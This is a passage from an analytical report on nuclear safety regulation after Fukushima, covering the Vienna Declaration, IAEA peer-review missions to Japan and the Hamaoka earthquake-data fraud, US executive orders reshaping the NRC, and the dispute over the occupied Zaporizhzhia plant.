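The United States led the opposition. Countries with older reactors argued that adding the most modern safety features would be prohibitively expensive and in some cases impossible. elEconomista's *US Europeans row over postFukushima nuclear safety step* quotes a senior State Department official as saying, "You are trying to drop a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen." The United States had 104 operating reactors at the time of the accident, more than any other country, and many were old. American experts warned that many might have to close if the treaty required major reconstruction.

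Hibbs traces the dispute to different ways of paying for safety. European regulators had for years made operators keep upgrading their plants, and the operators could afford it because they had been monopolies in regulated electricity markets. American plants faced more competition. Their owners made fewer expensive design changes and relied more on cheaper measures, which the industry and its regulator said were effective.

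The cost argument deserves some weight, because a government would be accepting an obligation without knowing how much it would cost. But the claim that old plants would have to shut went further than the Swiss wording, which left room to decide what was appropriate. If a plant could not be improved enough to protect the land around it, its neighbours also had good reason to want to know that.

The other main objection was delay. An amendment needs a two-thirds majority and then ratification by three-quarters of the parties, which meant 58 of the 77 at the time. Opponents said it would stall in national parliaments, according to The Japan Times (2015), and the United States added that some parties might never ratify it, leaving states under different rules. A 2005 amendment to another treaty, on the physical protection of nuclear material, was still not in force ten years after its adoption.

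The delay in ratification was a good reason not to rely on an amendment alone, but it did not justify rejecting one. The parties could have adopted a declaration with immediate effect and sent the amendment out for ratification at the same time. Some of the governments that raised the objection would also have caused the delay through their own reluctance.

Russia and Canada also opposed the amendment, although Canada had called the 2011 Action Plan timid. A government can consistently want more foreign reviewers and still refuse a binding rule about the design of its reactors, and the rule is likely to cost far more than the reviewers. European states overwhelmingly supported Switzerland, though some of their nuclear companies worried that governments would ignore the differences between old and new designs. Reactor vendors also lobbied to ensure that the requirements would not rule out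 their own designs or favour a competitor's.

### The Vienna Declaration

The diplomatic conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015, with about 72 countries present, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*. Rafael Mariano Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador to the IAEA and now its Director General, presided. The amendment did not gain consensus. Hibbs writes that its opponents had more or less ensured this in the preceding months by steering the parties towards a non-binding statement. The parties adopted that statement, the *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (IAEA, 2015), the same day.

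The Declaration has three principles. The first sets an objective for new plants, and the second calls for regular assessments of existing plants to find improvements that would bring them closer to that objective. The third calls for national rules to take account of the IAEA safety standards and, as appropriate, good practices identified at review meetings. The table compares the Declaration with the amendment it replaced.

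| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| New plants | Avoid releases that cause long-term contamination off the site | Mitigate such releases; avoid early releases and any large enough to need long-term protective measures |
| Existing plants | The same objectives "shall also be applied" | Regular assessments to find improvements "oriented to meet" the objective |
| Which improvements | "Appropriate" ones | "Reasonably practicable or achievable" ones, in a timely manner |
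| Legal force | Binding on states that ratified it | Principles to guide the parties "as appropriate" |
| Start | After three-quarters of the parties had ratified | Immediately |

The Declaration gives up little of substance for new plants. It is even more detailed in mentioning early releases, which are especially dangerous when people nearby have not had time to leave. It also covers the choice of site.

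The Declaration is weaker than the Swiss text on old plants. The Swiss text would have applied the objective itself to them, while the Declaration uses it to guide improvements and lets an operator stop when the next one is no longer reasonably practicable. For plants that already existed when a state joined the Convention, the Declaration repeats the binding duty in Article 6 in softer language, replacing "as a matter of urgency" with "in a timely manner". It adds a stated purpose for the improvements and an expectation that regulators will keep looking for them throughout a plant's life.

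France's regulator, which had supported the amendment, saw the outcome as a setback because it did not strengthen any country's legal obligations. But the Declaration had the advantage of covering every party at once, including those that would never have ratified an amendment.

### From the Declaration to the 2026 meeting

The parties attached instructions to the principles to give them some effect on the review meetings. Starting with the seventh meeting, in 2017, national reports were to reflect the principles and give an overview of planned and completed improvements at existing plants. The 2017 agenda was to include a peer review of the technical criteria that each country used to apply the principles. The parties also asked the IAEA to consider adding the principles' technical content to its safety standards. This last request may have been the most useful, because IRRS teams base their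 recommendations on those standards.

At their 2023 meeting, the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety reaffirmed their commitment to the Declaration's principles. Their summary report of April 2026 has three sentences on the Declaration, in which they recalled the 2023 reaffirmation, said that national reports "confirmed continued alignment" with the principles, and concluded that this reaffirmed their shared commitment.

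It is hard to learn much from this, because governments reported on their own alignment and the summary lists no plant that improved because of the Declaration and no improvement that is overdue. A reader would have to check each national report to find out which old reactors still fall short. The Declaration is also so general that a country would have difficulty reporting that it was out of alignment.

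### Did the Declaration achieve what the amendment sought?

Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* reports that the Declaration endorsed the amendment's main ideas, such as refitting old plants and limiting off-site contamination. That describes the text fairly, but the dates suggest that the Declaration did not lead to the same improvements at old plants as the amendment would have.

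The biggest upgrade programmes began well before 2015. Within weeks of the accident, the NRC set up a task force, which made twelve main recommendations in July 2011. In March 2012 the NRC ordered American operators to protect their emergency equipment against extreme natural events and to install instruments in their spent fuel pools. Owners of older General Electric boiling water reactors, the type used at Fukushima Daiichi, also had to have reliable hardened vents, which release gas before the pressure can break the containment around the reactor. Operators had to re-examine their earthquake and flood hazards, and the NRC began work on a rule for long blackouts.

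Stress tests covered 152 reactors in the European Union, Switzerland and Ukraine, and national regulators used the results to draw up action plans by early 2013. Together with the 104 American reactors, these made up nearly 60% of the world total at the time. A 2012 law required Japan's new regulator to write rules on severe accidents.

Much of this work took years, so operators completed some of it after February 2015. A vent or backup generator installed in 2016 under a 2012 order is not evidence that the Declaration worked. Such evidence would be a case where the principles led a regulator to require something after 2015 that it had not already planned. The three sentences in the 2026 summary include no such case.

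Not all of the earlier upgrades served the Swiss objective, either. The American orders were mainly meant to keep fuel cool and stop the containment from bursting, which makes a large release less likely. But a vent releases gas, and the resulting contamination depends on what is filtered out first. A plant could comply with an order to fit a reliable vent and still be unable to prevent long-term contamination if its core melted.

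The amendment might not have achieved much more, at least for many years. It would have bound only the states that ratified it, and the United States, Russia and Canada had little reason to ratify. The European Union put a similar objective into a binding directive in 2014, so most of the amendment's supporters were accepting the duty anyway. Switzerland's text also did not provide for inspections or penalties.

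The amendment could have mattered in a country outside the European Union that ratified it and later wanted to run an old reactor for another 20 years. Other parties could then have asked how the plant met a binding objective on contamination. Under the Declaration, the regulator can reply that further improvements are not reasonably practicable, and the other parties have no firm standard for disputing this.

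## Whether regulators act on what the missions recommend

Governments kept the reviews voluntary after Fukushima, so a recommendation has an effect only if the host country decides to carry it out. Japan has a long public record of how it responded. IAEA teams reviewed its regulator in 2007, 2016 and 2026, with a follow-up mission in 2020. The 2007 and 2016 teams both found that Japanese inspectors were not free to inspect a plant when they wanted to.

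### One recommendation, made twice

When the 2016 mission ended, Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who had assisted the team, said that the 2007 mission had also raised the inspection problem but that Japan had never acted on it (Associated Press, 2016, *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law*).

Shima was right that the problem was old. In 2007, the IAEA team had recommended that inspectors have access at any time and suggested finding a way to change the type and frequency of inspections without changing the law. But the team left inspection out of its five priorities, and it addressed both findings to the regulator, NISA, which could not amend the law that restricted its inspectors.

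Japan took some action when NISA introduced a new inspection system in 2009. But the legal restrictions stayed in place, even after the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA in 2012. The 2016 team wrote in its IAEA report that the approach "remains essentially the same 9 years later".

The team of 19 experts from 17 countries described how the restrictions worked. The NRA could not begin its inspection of a plant during a maintenance shutdown until the operator applied for it, which the team considered "highly unusual". The NRA inspected how the plant was run four times a year, for about two weeks each time, with a prescribed scope. Inspectors stationed near the plant also visited almost every day, but they relied on agreements with the operator for access, much as NISA's inspectors had, and the law did not count these visits as inspections. An inspector who noticed a problem had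 to get approval from the NRA's commissioners or a senior official before inspecting it formally, and only then could the NRA order the operator to correct it.

The law was not the only problem. A right to enter at any time would have done little for an inspector who looked only at the checklist. In one control room, the reviewers watched inspectors check the indicators on their list while paying no attention to numerous alarms or to what the operators were doing. At Fukushima Daiichi, inspectors measured the radiation from every container of low-level rubble instead of a sample, although the operator had already inspected it. New inspectors worked under a senior colleague for up to two years, but their formal training lasted only five or eight days, and there was no regular retraining.

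This time the team addressed its main recommendation on inspection, R9, to the government. The team called for a simpler law that would give inspectors a formal right of access to every site at any time, let officials at the lowest possible level decide on inspections when a problem arises, and let the NRA concentrate on the greatest risks.

### What Japan did by 2020

Within days of receiving the final report in April 2016, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) announced that it would revise laws, nearly double its inspection staff and send some inspectors to the United States for training (Insurance Journal, 2016). According to NRA slides, a new Regulatory Reform Office designed the inspection system and worked on amending the Reactor Regulation Act, the main law on nuclear plant safety. Parliament passed the amendment in 2017.

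The 2016 mission to Japan made 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Japan* (2020). A follow-up team of 12 experts, led by Ramzi Jammal of Canada, visited Tokyo from 14 to 21 January 2020 and closed 10 of the recommendations and 12 of the suggestions, or 85% of all findings. It also added five recommendations and one suggestion, mostly on the transport of radioactive material, which the 2016 mission had not covered. Japan then had ten open findings, including four from 2016.

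The team listed the inspection reform among the achievements. The press release hosted by the Nuclear Regulation Authority mentions a right to carry out unannounced inspections at any time, which the 2007 team had asked for twelve and a half years earlier.

The table follows three subjects through the main points of the three missions.

| Subject | 2007 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' access | Recommended access at any time | Recommended a formal right of access at any time | Credited Japan with the right to unannounced inspections |
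| Staff | Advised a plan for future staffing | Advised recruiting and training competent staff | Credited the NRA with new training programmes |
| Management system | Advised developing it further | Advised completing and fully implementing it | Advised fully implementing the new one |

A management system is the set of written procedures a regulator uses to plan, carry out and check its own work. The NRA could improve its system without asking parliament, but the system was still unfinished when the change that needed a new law was largely done. This is partly because the NRA had to start again in 2012. Such procedures also attract less attention from politicians than a rule that keeps inspectors out of nuclear plants.

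A follow-up team may close a finding before the work is finished. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Self-Assessment of Regulatory Infrastructure for Safety* (2019), which it prepared for the team, also treated findings as closed wherever the remaining work had a specific completion date. Some of the 22 closed findings may therefore still have had work outstanding. The new inspection system took full effect in April 2020, about ten weeks after the team left, so the reviewers could judge the law and the preparations but not how inspectors would use their new powers.

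### Why the second attempt worked

The 2007 and 2016 review teams gave Japan nearly the same advice on inspectors' access but got very different results, probably mostly because Japan had changed. By 2016 it had a new regulator, the NRA, that wanted the access powers, and a government that had to regain the public's trust before many reactors could restart. The NRA had told the reviewers that the inspection law was needlessly complex and that it planned to simplify the law, although nobody had begun drafting. It had also identified 24 issues of its own before the reviewers arrived.

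The 2016 mission was therefore not the only cause of the reform, but it probably helped. A regulator that asks parliament for more power over industry can expect resistance, and it can strengthen its case by citing a finding by experts from 17 countries that the law falls short of international standards. The NRA presented its plan as a response to the IAEA's review. Japan also formally requested the follow-up mission in August 2017, so officials knew that a team would return to check progress, which had not happened after the 2007 mission.

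According to the industry association JAIF, Jammal called the improvement "quite significant", which seems fair. The case suggests that a mission can speed up a reform the regulator already wants. It gives much less reason to expect a mission to bring about change where the regulator is content with things as they are, as NISA seems to have been.

### The falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

The inspection reform gave the NRA a better view of what happens inside a plant. But when the NRA reviews an application, it also has to judge calculations the operator made in its own offices. Chubu Electric Power manipulated such calculations for its Hamaoka plant for more than a decade.

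Hamaoka stands on the coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in the area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough. It has been shut down since 2011. Chubu applied for the safety review of reactor 4 in February 2014 and reactor 3 in June 2015. The review depended heavily on the design basis ground motion, the strongest shaking the plant must be built to withstand.

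Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), citing a committee of outside lawyers, reports that Chubu told the NRA it had generated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average as the representative wave. Its employees had actually picked the wave they wanted first, then selected the other 19 to make it look closest to the average. The lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208.

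An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard to detect. Suppose a model produces waves with strengths between 60 and 140, averaging 100. A sample of 20 chosen fairly would average about 100, and the wave chosen to represent it would have about that strength. An employee who wants the plant designed for a weaker earthquake chooses a wave of 75, then keeps 19 others between 60 and 90. These 20 waves average about 75, so the chosen one looks typical, and the plant is designed for shaking a quarter weaker than it should be. A regulator who receives only these 20 waves and recalculates the average will find it correct. To catch the manipulation, the regulator would have to see the discarded waves, fix the selection method in advance, or run the model itself.

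The NRA did not discover the improper earthquake data at Hamaoka. According to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026), the authority broadly approved the ground motion in September 2023 and approved the design basis tsunami in October 2024. Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering, told the newspaper that the data required such specialised knowledge that misconduct could flourish at a company without internal checks.

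A whistleblower exposed the manipulation to the NRA in February 2025 through the authority's whistleblower protection system, according to The Japan News' *Japan’s Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026). NRA staff interviewed the informant and met Chubu several times to check the details. The company investigated internally and admitted the misconduct in December. It made the affair public on 5 January 2026, and two days later the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, announced that the authority would scrap the review. He said the NRA would have to re-examine even the data it had already approved, or might reject the application altogether, according to The Independent's *Watchdog halts a Japanese nuclear plant's safety review*.

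The NRA might have learned of the falsification years earlier if Chubu's managers had listened to their own staff. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that the committee concluded the falsification had begun by about 2012, and that senior managers dismissed whistleblowers' warnings in 2019 and 2021. The committee did not directly link the president or the chairman to the manipulation. But ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that the committee found top management had made an early restart a key target and had harshly reprimanded the permit team for the slow review.

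Both men announced their resignations in September 2026, and Chubu said it would withdraw the applications and reapply after reforming itself. It then submitted an improvement plan (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, November 2026).

The IAEA's 2016 and 2020 teams both visited Japan while the falsification was going on. They can't fairly be blamed for missing it, because IRRS teams do not check an operator's calculations. In 2016 the reviewers praised as a good practice the NRA's speed in writing the lessons of Fukushima into its rules, including those on natural hazards. That praise may well have been deserved, since the operator used false data to get round strict new rules on earthquakes.

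Some of the 2016 team's advice came close to the problem. The reviewers urged both the NRA and the companies it regulates to strengthen a questioning attitude, and wrote that the NRA should better connect its reviews of applications with its inspections. An inspection of Chubu's modelling records might have turned up the discarded waves, but the reviewers were thinking of how the two processes together allow a plant to operate.

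### Independent in 2007, 2016 and 2026

The latest full mission ran from 26 January to 6 February 2026, starting less than three weeks after the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) announced that it was scrapping the Hamaoka review. The IAEA sent its report on 6 May, according to the NRA's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). Japan had already cited the result on 2 March, when Kaifu (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, told the other governments that the mission had confirmed that Japan had further strengthened its regulatory framework and had found its regulator highly independent.

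A mission's wording does not by itself show that a regulator is independent. The 2007 team called NISA "effectively independent". The 2016 team leader, Philippe Jamet, said in a press release that the NRA "has demonstrated its independence and transparency" (IAEA, 2016). A reader who had only the three verdicts could not tell which regulator sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Four kinds of evidence help to distinguish them: the law, the budget, refusals and enforcement.

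The clearest difference is in the law. After the accident, parliament took safety regulation away from METI and gave the NRA its own legal authority over nuclear plants. The act that created the NRA also states that it performs its duties independently, from a neutral and fair standpoint. That statement matters less than the transfer of powers, because the law in 2007 contained a similarly reassuring one.

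The follow-up team noted in 2020 that the government had increased the NRA's resources since 2016. More resources help with competence, but a government can also be generous to a regulator that gives it no trouble. A better test would be whether the NRA kept its funds and senior staff after making a decision the government disliked. It would also help to know where NRA officials go when they leave, since many NISA officials returned to other posts in METI.

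Refusals are stronger evidence because they cost somebody money. In 2016 the reviewers noted that the NRA could reject a site because of earthquakes, tsunamis or volcanoes, but they saw no evidence that it had done so. In November 2024 the NRA refused to approve the restart of Tsuruga 2, a reactor on the Sea of Japan coast, because of a possible active fault underneath. By September 2026, according to World Nuclear News, 15 Japanese reactors had resumed operation since the accident and 17 were under review. The application for Hamaoka 4 had been pending for more than 12 years. Slow reviews can reflect thoroughness or poor organisation, but a regulator that merely obeyed the industry would not have kept Chubu, the plant's owner, waiting so long.

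The best evidence on enforcement comes from Hamaoka, where the NRA stopped its review over an admitted fraud while Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government was trying to speed up restarts. NISA had been much less firm about the flooding risk at Fukushima Daiichi. The comparison slightly favors the NRA, though, because ignoring the fraud would have been almost impossible politically, whereas NISA faced a dispute over expensive protection against an uncertain hazard. Ordering costly work at a running plant based on disputed science would be a tougher test for the NRA.

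On this evidence, the 2026 verdict is much better founded than the 2007 one. However, almost all of the evidence comes from laws, decisions and news reports, which an outsider could have collected without the mission. Hamaoka also shows that an independent regulator can be deceived. Because the NRA is independent, nobody can force it to approve bad data, but it still has to notice that the data are bad.

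### What closure rates can and cannot measure

Japan's closure rate of 85% after four years is good evidence that the NRA took the 2016 mission seriously. Ranking countries by such rates would be a mistake, however, and the IAEA's warning against comparing numbers of findings applies here too. A high rate is easy to achieve if the team makes only modest recommendations. The rate also counts a new law on inspectors' access the same as a minor change to an internal guide.

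Countries that invite missions are also self-selected. A government that asks for a review, publishes the report and requests a follow-up was probably willing to improve anyway. The IAEA's reassuring analysis of post-Fukushima missions (2013) has the same limitation, because it covered only countries that had hosted one, and the others may have had worse problems.

A follow-up team can also close a finding without any plant having become safer. When the team closed 22 findings in January 2020, Chubu's false earthquake data were under review at the NRA. The findings concerned the regulator's powers, staff and procedures, so closing them did not depend on whether Chubu's data were correct. Better powers should make plants safer over time, but showing this requires evidence that inspectors used them and found faults, and that operators repaired those faults.

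Severe accidents are too rare to measure the benefit of reviews by comparing accidents in countries with and without them. Suppose half of the world's roughly 440 reactors are in countries that host missions, a reactor without reviews has a severe accident once in 5,000 years of operation, and reviews halve that rate, which would be a huge success. Over ten years, the expected number of accidents would be 0.44 in the group without reviews and 0.22 in the group with them, and there is about a 52% chance that neither group would have any. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need around 70 severe accidents to detect the difference reliably, which would take about 1,100 years at these rates.

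Smaller events, such as equipment failures and rule violations, are common enough to count, but the count depends on how hard inspectors look. Japanese inspectors can now enter a plant at any time, so they will probably find more violations than before, even if the plants are in better condition. Simply comparing the counts before and after the reform could therefore make a successful mission look harmful.

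A more practical study would compare findings within one country. The NRA identified 24 issues in its self-assessment, and the 2016 team made 26 findings, with some overlap. If the NRA dealt with problems the team had raised faster than equally difficult ones it had found alone, the mission probably made a difference. Researchers would have to judge difficulty without knowing the outcome, and they would need similar records from several countries. Even then, the result would show only whether missions make regulators change their procedures faster.

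Regulators could test more directly whether their reviewers can detect false data, the skill that was missing at Hamaoka. An outside team could prepare a realistic application with a few deliberate errors, such as a biased selection of seismic waves, and see whether the reviewers noticed them. This would take far more work than a few days of interviews, and few regulators would volunteer for it.

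## Political pressure, war and states outside the treaty

Peer review can help only where a national regulator can act on it. Since 2025, the US government has taken more control of its nuclear regulator, one of the most experienced in the world. Ukraine's regulator has lost access to a plant that Russian forces occupy. Iran has a power reactor but never joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

### New orders for the American regulator

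Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. According to the NRC, the public had become concerned that promotion was overshadowing regulation. Five commissioners head the agency. The president appoints them, with the Senate's consent, for staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The law lets a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

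Until 2025 the NRC could issue rules without sending them to the White House first. On 18 February 2025 President Donald Trump ended this exemption for all independent regulatory agencies. Under his order, the White House budget office reviews their planned rules, and an agency cannot finalise a significant one until that review is complete. The heads of these agencies must also regularly consult the White House and coordinate priorities with it.

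A second order, signed on 23 May 2025 and published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), concerns the NRC alone. It gives the agency nine months to propose a wholesale revision of its rules and 18 months to finish it, which makes the final deadline 23 November 2026. The new rules must require a decision within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within one year on an application to keep an existing one running. These time limits may be paused only if the applicant is at fault. The order enforces them by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can recover, so the agency would lose money on a review that overran.

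The NRC must also reorganise and cut staff, in consultation with the administration's cost-cutting team, although units that license new reactors may grow. Its panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, must shrink to the legal minimum and concentrate on novel questions. If the military or the Department of Energy has already tested a reactor design, the NRC may not revisit the risks they addressed. It must set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes once construction has begun.

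In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without citing any of the legal grounds for removal. The administration argues that a president may remove officials who exercise executive power on his behalf. Whatever the courts decide, the remaining commissioners now have reason to worry that their votes could lead to their dismissal.

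The NRC told the trade publication ExchangeMonitor, in *Trump wants wide-ranging NRC overhaul within 18 months* (2025), that it "will comply with White House directives". Agencies have to follow lawful orders, and Trump's order is subject to existing law, so the reply does not prove that the NRC had given up its judgement. But the NRC soon treated the order as a high priority. During a lapse in government funding that year, it posted a notice on web pages such as *The United States of America National Report* (2016) that it had ceased normal operations. It continued only critical work, including health and safety functions and the tasks in Trump's order.

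### The case for speed

The administration argues that the NRC's caution has done harm. According to the order, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The order blames hourly fees, which reward slow reviews, and a habit of guarding against remote risks while ignoring the drawbacks of not building, such as pollution from other power stations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes the aim as balancing safety concerns with the benefits of nuclear energy for the economy and national security. The administration wants to increase nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

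Some of this is fair. Congress had already told the NRC in 2024, with support from both parties, not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. The NRC took more than 26 months to grant Kairos Power a construction permit for Hermes, a small test reactor, and 16 months to grant one for the follow-up project, Hermes 2. An 18-month limit therefore looks realistic for a design the NRC already knows, but tight for an unfamiliar one.

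The number of reactors is weaker evidence, because the NRC cannot license plants that nobody wants to build. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* also points to economic pressure on existing plants, 13 of which closed permanently between February 2013 and April 2022. The NRC has been willing to extend the licences of existing plants. By August 2025 it had renewed the original 40-year licences of 97 reactors for another 20 years, and 13 of these had received a second renewal, bringing their licensed terms to 80 years.

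### Where the new rules could go wrong

A fixed deadline matters most when the regulator still has doubts as the deadline approaches. In January 2022, after 22 months, the NRC refused Oklo a licence for a small reactor in Idaho because Oklo had not supplied enough information on the worst credible accident or on which components were important to safety. The new time limits would still allow such a refusal, and would also let the NRC pause the deadline because the applicant was at fault. The outcome is harder to predict when an application is complete but unconvincing, because the NRC would have to either reject a project that the White House favoured or approve it despite the doubts.

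The Hamaoka case in Japan offers evidence both for and against time limits on reviews. More than a decade of review did not uncover the operator's false earthquake data, so extra time does not guarantee a better decision. But the whistleblower came forward only in the eleventh year. Under an 18-month limit, the Japanese regulator would have had to decide on the first application by August 2015, more than nine years before that.

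The order also calls for safety assessments to focus on "credible, realistic risks". This instruction is safe only if the people who decide which risks are credible have no stake in the answer. Before 2011, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi did not consider a 15-metre tsunami credible enough to build defences against.

The order also makes facilitating nuclear power part of the NRC's mission and requires it to weigh economic and national security benefits when it licenses a plant. This restores part of the conflict of interest that Congress removed in the 1970s. The change would work against the purpose of Article 8 of the Convention but may not breach it. The article requires a state to separate its regulator from *other* bodies that promote nuclear energy, and an American lawyer could argue that this separation is intact because the Department of Energy still does most of the promoting.

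The order's treatment of radiation could cause a clearer problem under the Convention. American limits are based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose and that no dose is completely safe. That assumption underlies the rule that operators must keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limits. The order calls the model unscientific and tells the NRC to reconsider both the model and the rule. But Article 15 of the Convention requires parties to keep exposure from their plants as low as reasonably achievable. If the final rules dropped the standard altogether, other parties could point to a specific duty that the United States was not meeting, which the treaty's general wording seldom allows. However, the order only requires the NRC to reconsider, and the agency could change the wording of the rule without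 changing what operators must do.

### What the other parties learned

In August 2025, after both orders and Hanson's dismissal, the NRC finished the American national report for the 2026 review meeting. To its credit, the agency reported that the February order had ended its exemption from White House review, and said it was "currently evaluating" the matter.

The sections on the regulator's independence mention neither the May order nor the dismissal. They state that a president may remove commissioners only for cause, and that the NRC works "without unwarranted influence from promotional or economic considerations". Three months earlier, the president had ordered the agency to consider economic benefits. A list of seven current regulatory issues includes the 2024 act of Congress and the use of artificial intelligence, but not the rewrite of all the agency's rules.

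Foreign regulators could learn about the May order without the report because it was public, and any party could ask about it. It is unclear whether anyone did. The contracting parties' 2026 summary does not mention American regulation, but their guidelines would have prevented them from naming the country in a safety finding. Its closest remark is that stable funding is essential to a regulator's independence. More may emerge if the NRC publishes its answers to the written questions, as it has done in supplements to earlier reports. Publication took 11 months after the March 2023 meeting. In July 2026, the NRC's *The United States of America National Report* listed no supplement to the latest report.

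The NRC did publish the findings from 2023, and they give little reason to expect a tough review. Most of the six challenges were to continue something the agency was already doing, such as preparing to license new reactors or "sustaining transformation". The country group also commended the agency for "adapting risk tolerance".

A more substantive challenge was for the United States to determine when to host another IRRS mission and what it should cover. The last mission took place in 2010, with a follow-up in 2014. The 2010 team dealt only with operating power reactors and was very satisfied. It made 2 recommendations and 20 suggestions and recorded 25 good practices. If the next mission is limited to the materials programme, as NRC staff have recommended, the reviewers will not examine how the new deadlines affect reactor safety.

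The three-year cycle is also too slow for changes like these. The deadline for written questions for the 2026 meeting was 15 December 2025, ten weeks before the NRC's proposed rules were due. The final rules are due in November 2026, and by the next meeting in April 2029 the NRC could have been licensing reactors under those rules for more than two years. So far, peer review has given other countries a little information about the American changes, but there is no public sign that it drew attention to them or slowed them down.

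### A regulator locked out of its own plant

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine has six reactors and is the largest in Europe. Russian forces seized it in March 2022. Ukraine's State Nuclear Regulatory Inspectorate claims authority over it under Ukrainian law, but its inspectors can no longer enter. Russia claims that its own regulator, Rostekhnadzor, has authority over the plant. The IAEA considers it a Ukrainian installation, according to the *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026).

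Ukraine's regulator has ordered all six of the plant's reactors to stay in cold shutdown, and the IAEA has recommended the same, but the regulator cannot send anyone to check that the operators are following the order. A reactor in cold shutdown produces no electricity, but its fuel still gives off heat, so the plant needs water and power for its pumps. In their statement to the 2026 review meeting, Euratom and 26 EU states warned that a restart would be dangerous because the site lacks sufficient cooling water, reliable grid power and regular maintenance.

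Damage to the grid is the most immediate worry. The UK government's *Nuclear safety, security and safeguards in Ukraine* (2026) cites an IAEA report on repeated damage to the power lines, switching systems and substations that Ukraine's nuclear plants rely on. It says the risk is far beyond anything foreseen in the plants' original design. The EU told the IAEA's Board of Governors that the plant's layers of protection were eroding further. A war can knock out both the grid and the backup generators, as the earthquake and tsunami did at Fukushima. Licensing offers little protection here because a plant's design basis does not include shelling.

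### Russia's report on a Ukrainian plant

In its national report for the 2026 meeting, Russia stated that Zaporizhzhia had come under its jurisdiction. The word "jurisdiction" matters because the Convention defines a party's nuclear installations as those under its jurisdiction. If the other parties had not objected, Russia could have cited their silence as acceptance.

Britain objected that under Article 4 only Ukraine may report on the plant. That article requires each party to take the legal and administrative steps needed to carry out its duties, within the framework of its national law. It does not mention occupied plants, so the British argument also depends on the claim that only a state that lawfully owns or regulates a plant can take such steps and credibly report on them. This is persuasive as law, but it leaves the parties without a reliable account of the plant, because Ukraine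 cannot inspect it and Russia, which controls the site, has no right to report on it.

Euratom and the 26 states listed ten articles of the treaty that Russia was preventing Ukraine from fulfilling, including those on inspection, staffing and emergency drills. Eleven more countries, among them Canada, Japan and Ukraine, aligned themselves with the statement. With Britain, that makes 39 of the 98 contracting parties. The United States was not among them, and Hungary was the only EU member missing. European regulators had made a similar protest two weeks before the meeting, in ENSREG and WENRA's *Statement on the safety of the Ukraine's civil nuclear installations* (2026).

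Britain asked the meeting to reject Russia's reporting. Rejection was never likely, because the parties adopt their summary by consensus and Russia is one of them. The summary records that "one Contracting Party" could only partially fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict, but it does not name the country or say who had taken control. A footnote adds that some parties made "disagreeing statements" on the reporting about Zaporizhzhia, and refers readers to a separate report by the meeting's president. The meeting neither accepted nor rejected the Russian claim, but the European states still welcomed the summary's mention of the situation.

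Rafael Mariano Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, had urged delegates at the opening to take geopolitical disputes to other forums and protect the Convention's technical work. His concern is understandable, since a quarrel over one plant could have blocked the review of all the others. But geopolitical and technical matters are hard to separate here, because whether a regulator can enter a plant is a technical question under Articles 7 and 8, and about the most basic one its peers could ask. Meanwhile, Russia gave one of the three presentations at the meeting's special session on strengthening national regulatory capabilities.

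Despite all this, Ukraine submitted a full national report and put 276 written questions to other parties, about 5% of the total.

### What the IAEA's staff can do on site

The IAEA keeps staff at Zaporizhzhia, at Ukraine's other nuclear plants and at substations that matter for their safety. They observe conditions, record damage and military activity, and send their findings to the Director General, who reports to the agency's member states. At Zaporizhzhia, these reports give other governments first-hand information that the lawful regulator can no longer collect.

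The staff have no regulatory powers. They can recommend that a reactor stay shut down, but they cannot order a repair, suspend an operator or decide who works in the control room. They also depend on whoever controls the site to let them in. The European statement stressed the need for access "without limitation" and for regular rotation of the experts, which suggests that neither is guaranteed.

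Grossi has also set out seven "indispensable pillars" for nuclear safety during armed conflict, including a secure power supply from the grid. The pillars are useful because observers can compare each attack with a published principle. But they are not part of the Convention, and attacks on the grid have continued.

At the review meeting, Ukraine put its objections on the public record and its supporters stated theirs. Most of the detailed information came from IAEA staff on the ground, whose presence does not depend on the Convention. Some parties are helping to maintain safety at plants affected by the war, and others have strengthened their own emergency plans in case of a radioactive release. These efforts have not given Ukraine's regulator access to the plant.

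### The reactor that nobody reviews in Vienna

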